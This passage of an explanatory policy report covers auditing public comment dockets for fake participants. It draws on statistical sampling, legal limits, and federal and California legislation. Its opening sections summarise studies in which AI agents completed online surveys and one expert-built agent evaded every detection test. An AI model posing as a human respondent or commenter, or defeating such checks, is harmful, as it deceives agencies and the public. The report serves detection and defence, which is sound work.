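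Later tests suggest that such agents are present in real surveys but are still rare on the better platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported on a Prolific-funded study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The tool had made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by humans. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool. Even if those test results are accurate, zero false alarms in 124 tests is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.4 percent, so the flags on the 12 companies' responses could all be false.

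The best evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, to learn how often real humans fail. Five tests worked well, including measures of typing and instructions that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent (Prolific) to 41 percent (Mechanical Turk). If the tests catch every agent and real people online fail as often as those tested in person, the Rogan-Gladen correction puts the share of agents at about 4 percent on Prolific and 40 percent on Mechanical Turk. Some people online may have failed because they pasted text or looked things up, in which case these figures are too high.

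Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could beat the tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey. One designer, who had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that was never caught. However, that designer left out one of the five tests to avoid breaking browser terms. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

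That price is too high for people who want to earn money from surveys, who are the ones deploying agents now, as Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*. It would hardly deter a fabricator, who needs convincing answers only for the fakes that the auditor draws. If the true inauthentic share is 20 percent, a sample of 683 comments would include about 137 fakes, and answering for all of them at $6.23 each would cost around $850. A verification message is also much easier to answer than a survey, because the agent only has to say yes and perhaps add a sentence about how it heard of the proposal.

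Cheaper agents exist too. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the hardware and electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all, and Cloudflare's traffic screening caught none. The agents differed most from the 3,242 human respondents in their written answers. The researchers tested the agents in January and February 2026, some with models that were already old, so current agents probably write more convincingly.

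AI companies' safeguards offer some protection, but a fabricator can avoid them by choosing another model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers asked consumer AI agents to fill in surveys 270 times. The agents sometimes refused on ethical grounds, and one gave itself away by pasting its answers.

An auditor who relies on the content of replies will therefore have to keep improving the tests as agents get better. The independent channel is a stronger defence because an agent can't answer a letter that never reaches it. Westwood similarly thought that surveys sampling people by postal address were probably immune. Zhang and colleagues advise auditors who do use content tests to vary them, because the successful agent got through by knowing the specific tests. This conflicts somewhat with the need for transparency, but an agency could deposit its test plan with an outside body before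 the draw and publish it afterwards.

### Real people who agree without reading

A fabricator could also pay real people to submit comments under their names instead of inventing people. Such comments are authentic if the people knowingly agree, even if they never read them, so an accurate audit would find a low inauthentic share. Officials could easily read too much into that result, because the docket might still contain thousands of comments expressing opinions that hardly anyone holds.

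Survey researchers have already met this problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman found an international industry of people who fill in surveys for money, trade advice on how to get into them, and buy and sell worker accounts. Many respondents who looked like bots were people abroad with limited English.

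To help with this, an auditor can ask people how they came to comment, whether they received anything for it, and whether they saw the letter before it went out. Suppose that of 100 resolved comments, 5 are inauthentic and 40 come from people who got a reward and hadn't seen the text. The agency should report the two numbers separately, because adding them up to 45 percent "fake" would be wrong and would insult people who may sincerely agree with what they sent.

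For the auditor, a shift to recruiting real people is still progress. If each recruit costs a dollar and each invented comment costs five cents, 5,000 recruits cost $5,000, compared with $250 for the same number of invented comments. More importantly, the campaign can only get as many participants as it can find and persuade.

### Spreading fakes thinly

A fabricator with many interests could put a few fake comments in each of many dockets. Suppose 100 dockets have 2,000 comments each, and 20 in every docket are fake. An auditor who samples 59 comments from one docket has only a 45 percent chance of drawing at least one fake, and learns little about the share of fakes even after drawing one.

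Pooling the dockets restores the precision. A random sample of 300 from all 200,000 comments has a 95 percent chance of including at least one fake and includes three on average. The auditor can then compare contact details, timing and campaign platforms across dockets, and may find that the fakes came from the same operator. The auditor can't use the pooled sample to estimate the share of fakes in any single docket, so an agency that wants to rely on one docket still has to audit it separately.

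Spreading also limits the fabricator's influence, because 20 comments out of 2,000 will rarely change anyone's mind. Small dockets are at greater risk. Marcum and Paine, who have both handled public comments as federal officials, note that dockets on scientific and statistical matters usually draw far fewer comments, most of them technical. A few dozen well-written fakes from supposed specialists could dominate such a docket without making it large enough to attract attention.

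If an agency audits only dockets above 10,000 comments, fabricators know they are safe in smaller ones. The agency would do better to audit the largest dockets every time and choose some of the smaller ones at random, using a public seed that nobody can know until the comment period closes.

### Framing the other side

If agencies start to distrust any side with a high share of inauthentic comments, someone may file obvious fakes in support of their opponents. Suppose a side has 10,000 authentic comments and a rival files 10,000 fakes supporting it. The auditor correctly estimates that 50 percent of the side's comments are inauthentic, but the agency would be wrong to conclude that this side cheated or to take its authentic comments less seriously.

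The agency can remove most of the incentive by reporting the estimated number of authentic comments on each side. Here that is 20,000 × 0.5, or 10,000, the same as before the rival interfered. The fakes still do some harm because they make the count less precise. With 400 resolved cases, the margin of error is about 980 comments, but it would have been close to zero without the fakes. If the planted comments are crude enough to recognise as a group, the auditor can put them in their own stratum and recover much of the lost precision.

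The agency also shouldn't name a culprit based on who seems to benefit. Identifying one requires payment records or other evidence from outside the docket.

### Denying genuine comments

People can also falsely deny comments they did submit. A group could ask its own members to comment for the opposing side and then deny having done so when the auditor writes to them. Others might deny a real comment because they regret it or fear their employer. False denials lower specificity, so they inflate the estimate most when few comments are fake. If 2 percent of comments were fake and 3 percent of genuine commenters denied theirs, an auditor who made no other errors would report 4.9 percent, more than double the true share. If half the comments were fake, the same rate of false denials would add only 1.5 points.

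Florida asks for denials on a large scale through notices to petition signers. The state cancels a petition if the voter returns the form and swears that someone forged or misrepresented the signature, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2025). Orange County's letter also warns that knowingly making a false official statement is a crime, according to the county's Supervisor of Elections.

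In three months, the state received more than 1,700 such replies, at a time when officials had verified about 675,000 petitions, according to the Miami Herald's *State pushing Florida elections offices to review marijuana amendment petitions*. That is about a quarter of 1 percent, but it is a poor estimate of forgery because it leaves out victims who threw the letter away and includes anyone who signed and then forgot or lied. *Did you mean to sign that ballot amendment petition?* (Dworkin, 2025) reported that the county's elections supervisor worried voters might mistake the letter for a scam. The PCAOB standard doesn't let company auditors rely solely on requests that people answer only if they object, because such requests provide much less evidence.

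An auditor of comments should ask everyone for a yes or no answer, and could ask them to affirm that their answer is true. Any warning against false answers shouldn't be too stern, because a frightened person may not reply. The organiser's sign-up records can help expose false denials. A cluster of denials would be suspicious if those people had all signed up with working phone numbers and confirmed them at the time.

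### The chance of catching one fake

Fabricators care less about the auditor's margin of error than about whether they will be caught. Discovery sampling gives that chance if verification always works. If it works only some of the time, each draw exposes a fake with probability *pv*, where *p* is the inauthentic share and *v* is the sensitivity of the verification. The chance of catching at least one in *n* draws is

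1 − (1 − *pv*)ⁿ

For 100 sampled comments, this gives:

| Inauthentic share | Verification always works | Works half the time | Works one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 39% | 18% |
| 5% | 99% | 92% | 63% |
| 20% | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |

If 5 percent of comments are fake, an auditor who draws 100 has a 99 percent chance of catching at least one when verification exposes every fake it checks (*v* = 1), and a 63 percent chance when it exposes one in five (*v* = 0.2). Drawing 500 comments would bring the chance back to 99 percent. But if every fake can pass verification, *v* is zero and no sample is large enough to catch one.

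The formula also assumes no false alarms. If verification wrongly flags 2 percent of authentic comments, a sample with 95 authentic comments will include at least one false flag 85 percent of the time. A single flag should therefore lead to an investigation, but it is much too weak to justify a penalty.

An auditor can measure *v* by planting known fakes. GAO has done something similar by sending invented applicants to the federal health insurance marketplace. GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025) reported that the marketplace approved subsidised coverage for all four invented applicants for 2024. In 2025 it approved 18 of 20, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025). GAO cautioned that these results can't be generalised to everyone enrolled.

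A comment auditor could slip 50 invented commenters into the investigators' caseload without adding them to the docket. If the investigators recognise 40, the audit's sensitivity is about 80 percent, with a margin of error of 11 points. Some of the planted fakes should have working inboxes and AI-written replies, because crude fakes alone would make the audit look better than it is. Even then, the test covers only the tactics its designers thought of.

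### Whether fabrication still pays

Getting caught deters people only if they lose something by it. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other, who can't check everything, decides how often to inspect.

Suppose a fabricator expects to gain *B* from a successful campaign and spends *C* on generating it. The agency audits a fraction *a* of dockets, and an audit catches the campaign with probability *D*, which makes the fakes worthless. Investigators then trace the fabricator with probability *t* and impose a fine *F*. The expected profit is

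*B* − *C* − *aD*(*B* + *tF*)

Fabrication stops paying when this falls below zero, which means that the agency must audit more than this fraction of dockets:

*a* = (*B* − *C*) / [ *D*(*B* + *tF*) ]

The table shows how many dockets the agency would have to audit to make fabrication unprofitable. It assumes a campaign of 5,000 fake comments in a docket of 100,000, worth $200,000 to its sponsor. At five cents per comment, the text costs $250. At the 49 cents that the FCC campaign paid per fake comment, it would cost $2,450, still only about 1% of the gain. The agency samples 100 comments from each docket it audits, and investigators trace one in four of the campaigns they catch. The fine is the $5,000 that Florida's law charges a petition's sponsor for each form on which a circulator signs someone else's name or a fictitious one.

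| Penalty | Verification always works | Works one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| $5,000 for each fake caught in the sample | 97% | Impossible |
| $5,000 for each fake in the campaign | 3.1% | 4.9% |

Without a penalty, even auditing every docket wouldn't deter a fabricator, who risks only $250 of text and would accept even a tiny chance of success. Fining only the fakes in the sample barely helps, since there are about five of them. Using those fakes to find the rest of the batch raises the fine to $25 million, which is enough to deter fabricators even if verification is poor and audits are occasional.

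These results depend heavily on *t*. Investigators never found the source of 1.6 million of the FCC's fake comments. The first row of the table applies to an operator whom nobody can trace or fine. In that case, the agency can only try to limit the damage by estimating how many comments are authentic.

The agency is tempted to stop auditing, because an audit that finds nothing looks like a waste of money. If an audit costs *K*, catches a campaign with probability *D*, and prevents harm worth *H* when it does, then auditing pays for itself only if fabricators target more than *K*/(*DH*) of dockets. With $100 for each of 100 people and 100 hours of preparation at $60 an hour, *K* is $16,000. If *H* is $200,000 and verification always works (*D* = 1), the break-even point is about 8 percent of dockets. When fabrication falls below that, an agency that decides case by case will stop auditing,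 and fabricators will return. In the model, fabricators end up targeting 8 percent of dockets, where neither side gains by changing its strategy.

A larger fine doesn't lower that 8 percent, because *F* isn't in the formula. It only lets the agency audit less often. The agency does better if it commits in advance, for example by publishing a rule that it will audit one docket in ten, chosen at random. In the example with the large fine, that is at least twice the rate needed, so a fabricator who does the calculation would stay away from every docket. The agency then has to keep paying for audits that mostly find nothing.

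## What agencies and legislatures can do with an estimate

Suppose an audit of 700 comments estimates that about 30 percent of a docket of 100,000 is inauthentic. The auditor has identified about 200 fakes, but the agency does not know which of the unchecked comments are the other 29,800 or so.

Deleting comments would therefore be a mistake. If the agency threw out 30,000 unchecked comments at random, it would lose about 21,000 authentic ones, and the rest of the docket would still be 30 percent inauthentic.

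The overall share also doesn't show which side has more real supporters. If 60,000 comments oppose the rule, 40,000 support it, and 30 percent of the total are fabricated, either side could have more real comments.

| Where the 30,000 fakes are | Authentic opponents | Authentic supporters |
|---|---|---|
| All among opponents | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Spread evenly | 42,000 | 28,000 |
| All among supporters | 60,000 | 10,000 |

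An agency that wants to say anything about the balance of opinion needs a separate estimate for each side.

### Arguments still need answers

Federal agencies must "consider and respond to significant comments", according to a 2015 Supreme Court case cited in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). An estimate doesn't weaken this duty, because staff can check most arguments without knowing who made them. Bridget Dooling, who co-wrote the report behind the recommendation, told Nextgov/FCW (*Spamming democracy*, 2023) that agencies already have experience fact-checking comments and judging their merits.

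Some comments are valuable mainly because of who sent them. A mother who writes that fumes from a heater made her child ill offers evidence that only she has. The 30 percent estimate is a good reason to contact her, but staff shouldn't discount her testimony by 30 percent. Relying on the number of similar reports is also risky, because one operator could have written them all. If twelve people report the same illness, and each letter independently has a 30 percent chance of being fake, the chance that all twelve are fake is about 1 in 1.9 million, but staff can't assume that the letters are independent.

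ACUS accepts that an agency might rely on a comment it knows is falsely attributed. In that case, it recommends that the agency put an anonymised copy in the docket and disclose its reliance when it publishes the final rule. This is sensible because a court or critic can then see what the agency relied on, and the person whose name was stolen no longer appears to endorse the comment.

### Publishing, checking further, reopening and prosecuting

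An agency's cheapest option is to publish the estimate with its bounds. Suppose that of 700 sampled comments, 189 were inauthentic, 441 were authentic and 70 remained unresolved. Inauthentic comments make up 30 percent of the resolved comments. They make up 27 percent of the full sample if all the unresolved comments are authentic, and 37 percent if none are. Allowing for sampling error, the agency could report a range of 24 to 41 percent.

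The agency should also publish the raw numbers, because other people will repeat the finding imprecisely. In a letter supporting a state bill on AI comments, a coalition of Californian local government associations said that "many" of the people contacted about the South Coast emails had been unaware of them, when the number was three. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), quotes the letter without correcting it.

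An agency can publish its estimate and still meet its duty to answer arguments, but publishing may harm people who wrote real comments, because readers may start to doubt all of them. The agency can limit the harm by reporting the estimated number of authentic comments along with the share of fakes, and by basing any warning on the lower bound of that share.

A full check makes sense for a small docket or a small group of important comments, such as letters from people who live beside a proposed mine. For 100,000 comments, it would cost millions and probably leave thousands unresolved. If staff wrongly classify a real comment as fake and remove it unread, the agency may also break the law by failing to answer a significant point. Staff should therefore read and answer the arguments in every comment they exclude from the count.

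An agency can also reopen the comment period. This could help if fabricated comments have cast doubt on evidence the agency needs, or if people want to correct what someone else said in their names. The agency still has to consider comments from the first round, and it may have to answer new points from the second. A general reopening also helps anyone who wants to delay the rule. An opponent could file 30,000 crude fakes, wait for the audit to find them, and gain several months. The agency would do better to reopen comment only on the facts in doubt, with a short deadline and better checks on the submission form.

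ACUS notes that false attribution may be a crime under state or federal law. An estimate alone can't support a charge, so referring the matter to prosecutors is useful mainly because the fakes in the sample identify victims who can testify that they never commented. Investigators can also use those fakes to look for other comments from the same source. The agency needs to preserve network logs and upload records before its systems delete them. It can issue the rule before the investigation ends, as long as it has answered the arguments and doesn't rely on the suspect evidence.

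### Should the number of comments matter at all?

If agencies ignored how many comments were for or against a rule, fabricating a majority would be pointless. In a separate statement on the ACUS recommendation, Richard Pierce, a law professor and senior fellow, argued that these numbers "should not, and cannot, be a factor" in the decision. He blamed mass, computer-generated and fraudulent comments on the mistaken belief that rulemaking is a kind of referendum. Another senior fellow, Randolph May, broadly agreed, but added that both sides in the net neutrality fight had evidently assumed that winning the comment battle would help them.

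Pierce is right about questions of fact. A chemical doesn't become safer because 90,000 people write that it is safe. People also decide for themselves whether to comment, so even a docket with no fabricated participants is a poor measure of public opinion.

However, many rules involve value judgments. In her own statement, the legal scholar Nina Mendelson agreed that rulemaking isn't a plebiscite, but argued that the public's views are still relevant when a statute asks an agency to weigh things like recreation against mining on public land. Her example was the Coast Guard's plan for live-fire zones in the Great Lakes, which the agency considered justified and low-risk but eventually abandoned. She thought the Coast Guard would have discovered strong public resistance if it had seriously asked for comments. In her view, a large volume of comments can be a "yellow flag" that prompts an agency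 to investigate why people care.

A rough estimate is enough for Mendelson's purpose. Suppose an agency that usually gets 50 comments receives 20,000. If 30 percent are inauthentic, 14,000 are real. Even if 95 percent are inauthentic, 1,000 are real, and the agency still has reason to find out what worries the people who wrote them. It needs a much more precise estimate only if it wants to claim that most commenters are on one side.

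The practical objection to Pierce is that officials respond to numbers whatever scholars advise, as the South Coast board probably did. Members of boards and legislatures are often politicians, and they are allowed to care what is popular. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, asked in Planning Magazine, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" An official who will look at the count anyway is better off with an audited one. An agency that does ignore the count should say so when it proposes the rule, and should not boast about the total later if it favors the agency's position.

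Legislatures have the most to gain from an estimate. In Washington State, people can register online as for or against a bill without testifying, and entries on the state's 2026 income tax bill were disputed. These entries contain little more than a name and a position, so if the name is false, there is no argument that might still be worth answering. A legislature also has no general duty to respond to each point, so it can discount the totals more freely than an agency can. But a committee may vote within days of a hearing, so its staff would have to draw the sample as soon as registration closes and telephone people immediately.

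### Legal limits on asking people

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, most federal agencies need approval from OMB, the White House budget office, before putting identical questions to ten or more people. An agency that wants to survey commenters normally has to publish two notices first, one with 60 days for comment and another with 30, so approval takes at least three months. Surveying only nine people avoids the requirement, but even if all nine confirmed their comments, the agency could rule out only an inauthentic share above 28 percent.

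GAO is exempt from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which is one reason it was well placed to email more than 10,000 commenters. The Act also doesn't apply to state and local bodies, such as California's air districts. Other federal agencies could ask OMB for a generic clearance, which covers a series of similar, low-burden surveys in advance. They would then have the questions ready before a suspicious docket appeared. Congress could instead make GAO responsible for the audits, which would also reassure commenters who distrust the agency writing the rule.

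The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts how federal agencies disclose personal records, and generally forbids them to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. Agencies may keep such records if a statute or the person concerned authorises them, or if they fall within an authorised law enforcement activity. A comment that someone chose to submit is unlikely to be a problem, but an audit file that lists people's names, their positions and investigators' notes on whether they exist carries more legal risk. The safest course is to ask commenters for permission on the form, keep the audit file away from the staff who write the rule, and delete contact details after a fixed period that is long enough for a second team to check the verdicts.

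Anonymous comments limit what an audit can cover. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets, and federal law doesn't require commenters to identify themselves. In California, people can speak at local government meetings under an alias, as the advocacy group Oakland Privacy pointed out to the Assembly committee. An auditor can count anonymous comments and report them separately, but can't fairly demand that the commenters come forward. Fabricators can file anonymously too, though they then give up the appearance of thousands of named supporters.

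### What the Administrative Conference recommends

The 2021 recommendation mostly concerns comments that an agency has already identified as mass, computer-generated or falsely attributed. Under it, agencies should let people report comments that misuse their names, even after the deadline, and request that those comments be removed or anonymised. Agencies should note in the docket when they remove or flag a comment. They should count identical comments in the total they report and, if they have the resources, also report the number of identical comments separately.

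ACUS didn't recommend estimating how many false attributions remain undiscovered. This gap is important because a reporting system captures only the false attributions that victims happen to notice and report. A docket with 50 complaints might contain 50 misattributed comments or 50,000.

ACUS is now returning to the subject. In April it sought consultants to study how agencies receive, analyse and respond to comments, including with AI, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). Their fees are capped at $25,000 in total, and they are to take part in a meeting of the full membership in December 2027 or June 2028. PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* lists an October 2026 notice in which ACUS asked the public for comments on the project. The project description doesn't mention sampling, but the project is broad enough to include it.

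### The federal bill

In Congress, the Comment Integrity and Management Act, H.R. 9643, would turn some of the 2021 advice into law. The House Oversight Committee considered it in July 2026. Its main terms, in U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which the committee's chairman offered, are as follows:

- Agencies must verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment.
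- They must label mass comments, as far as practicable, in a form that both people and software can read.
- OMB must issue guidance within 240 days, and each agency must have a policy on mass and computer-generated comments within a year.
- GAO must report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them.

The bill would do little about fabricated participants. It defines mass comments and computer-generated comments but not falsely attributed ones, the third category in the ACUS recommendation. A person who types in stolen names could pass the check because they are human. GAO's report would be the closest thing to an audit, but it would measure how many comments software wrote, which is a poor guide to how many participants are fake.

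The labels could help an auditor divide a docket into strata. The substitute is also better for auditors than the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026). The original would have let agencies post one copy of a mass comment with a count of the others, which would have kept outsiders from sampling the names that weren't posted.

Clay Higgins, the sponsor of H.R. 9643, said he had changed the bill to meet the Democrats' concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The committee voted 24–19 on July 22 to send an amended version to the full House, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Only Republicans voted in favour and only Democrats against, according to Legis1. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Technology and Public Commenting* reported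 that a similar bill left the same committee with bipartisan support in 2024. If H.R. 9643 doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### California's new law

California has gone further with Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The Assembly had passed it 74–0, and the Senate had agreed to the final version 37–0. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems and robots are not "persons" or "members of the public" for the purposes of the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. The law should take effect on January 1, 2027.

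It also forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person submitted information to a government agency. This comes close to a ban on inauthentic comments, but it applies only if the fabricator uses AI. Prosecutors would need another law to charge a company that pasted one human-written letter under a million stolen names. The new ban also has no penalty of its own, so its deterrent effect is uncertain.

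People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The Assembly committee proposed this protection partly to help people with disabilities. It clearly covers a resident who asks a chatbot to draft one letter, but it is less clear whether it covers someone whose AI agent comments on every agenda item in the county.

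According to the committee, an earlier transparency law requires large AI companies to provide detection tools for audio, images and video. Agencies may use these tools to check for AI, but the tools may be little help with typed letters and can't show whether the named person agreed to send one.

The First Amendment Coalition, a group that defends open government, feared that an agency could declare a real person to be an AI and leave their comment out of the record. This risk is serious when officials have to judge individual comments without clear criteria. A sampling audit mostly avoids it, because the agency can estimate the inauthentic share without excluding anyone's comment.

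### What to collect when people comment

Auditors can check comments much more easily if the comment form has collected information they can verify. The kinds of information it could collect differ in what they prove and how much they require of genuine commenters.

| Evidence | What it shows | How a fabricator could get round it | Burden on real commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code | Almost nothing by itself | Type in a real one | A few seconds |
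| Confirmed email | Someone controls the inbox | Open inboxes in bulk | About a minute |
| Register match | The named person exists | Copy a real person's details | Gives up name and address, and fails people who aren't registered |
| Personhood credential | A distinct real person took part | Rent credentials from real people | Needs a prior identity check and usually a device |

A commenter confirms an email address by clicking a link sent to it. This removes mistyped addresses, so a later audit should get fewer misleading bounces, but a fabricator can also click the link.

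An auditor can match the name against a voter roll or similar register to get an independent postal address for a later check. Many states limit who may use their voter rolls and for what purpose, so an agency would need to review those limits before designing the form.

A personhood credential digitally proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. A trusted issuer, such as a passport office, checks the person once and gives them a cryptographic key. When the person comments, the website can verify that they hold a valid credential and recognise a second comment made with the same one, but it doesn't receive their name. This suits anonymous comment well in principle, and it would let an agency count participants instead of submissions. However, a credential can't stop its holder from signing with somebody else's name, and requiring one would shut out people without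 the necessary documents.

An agency could get much of the benefit of a confirmation step more simply, by telling people that an independent office will contact a few hundred randomly chosen commenters and asking for a phone number or postal address. A one-minute confirmation step takes 100,000 commenters a total of about 1,670 hours. If an auditor instead contacts 460 people and each spends ten minutes answering, the total is 77 hours. Giving contact details also takes everyone a little time, but the agency can make them optional and treat comments without them as a separate stratum.

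Two people interviewed by Planning Magazine suggested light checks. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback, wanted to validate who commenters are and which community they represent, for example by asking for their ZIP code or their stake in the issue. He suggested granting them anonymity after validation. Kelly Hickler, a planner, worried that fear of data leaks would discourage people, and also preferred small checks such as ZIP codes. These checks are easy for commenters, but an auditor can't contact anyone with only a ZIP code. South Coast is considering human verification for all submissions, which would be a heavier burden than sampling or an optional address.

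### Whether checks put people off

Two randomised experiments in *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E‐Rulemaking* (Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) provide some evidence on how the public reacts to spam and screening. American adults saw a shortened version of a real proposal on gun sales, followed by public comments. Some saw only unique comments, while others saw duplicates from both sides. In the second experiment, participants also read that the agency filtered comments using human staff, AI or both. Participants then rated, among other things, their willingness to use Regulations.gov and the legitimacy of the resulting rule on five-point scales.

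Those two ratings varied with how involved people already felt in the issue. In the second experiment, the most involved group averaged 4.03 for willingness to comment, compared with 2.33 for the least involved. Neither the duplicates nor the method of filtering made a significant difference to either rating.

This is mildly reassuring for an agency that wants to use a detector to help estimate the inauthentic share. But the experiments had only 149 and 250 participants. In the second, 87 people read about AI filtering and 82 about human filtering. Comparing groups of that size would probably reveal a half-point difference in willingness to comment, but could easily miss a quarter-point difference. The participants were also paid, and they only said what they would do in a hypothetical case.

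Andreu Perez and colleagues didn't test identity checks. People give up nothing when they're told that software sorts the comments, but handing over a home address might worry an immigrant, or an employee who wants to criticise her employer's industry. Their study also didn't describe the duplicates as fabrications, so the results don't show how people would react to learning that 30 percent of a docket is inauthentic.

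An agency could measure the burden by randomly assigning visitors to different forms. Suppose 62 percent of 10,000 people who start a plain form finish it, compared with 57 percent of another 10,000 whose form requires email confirmation. The check has reduced completion by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4. Some of those who gave up may have been fabricators, so the agency should telephone a random sample of people who left a number but never confirmed. It should also compare the drop for each side of the issue, because a check that discourages 2 percent of one side and 15 percent of the other would distort the docket even if it kept out every fake.
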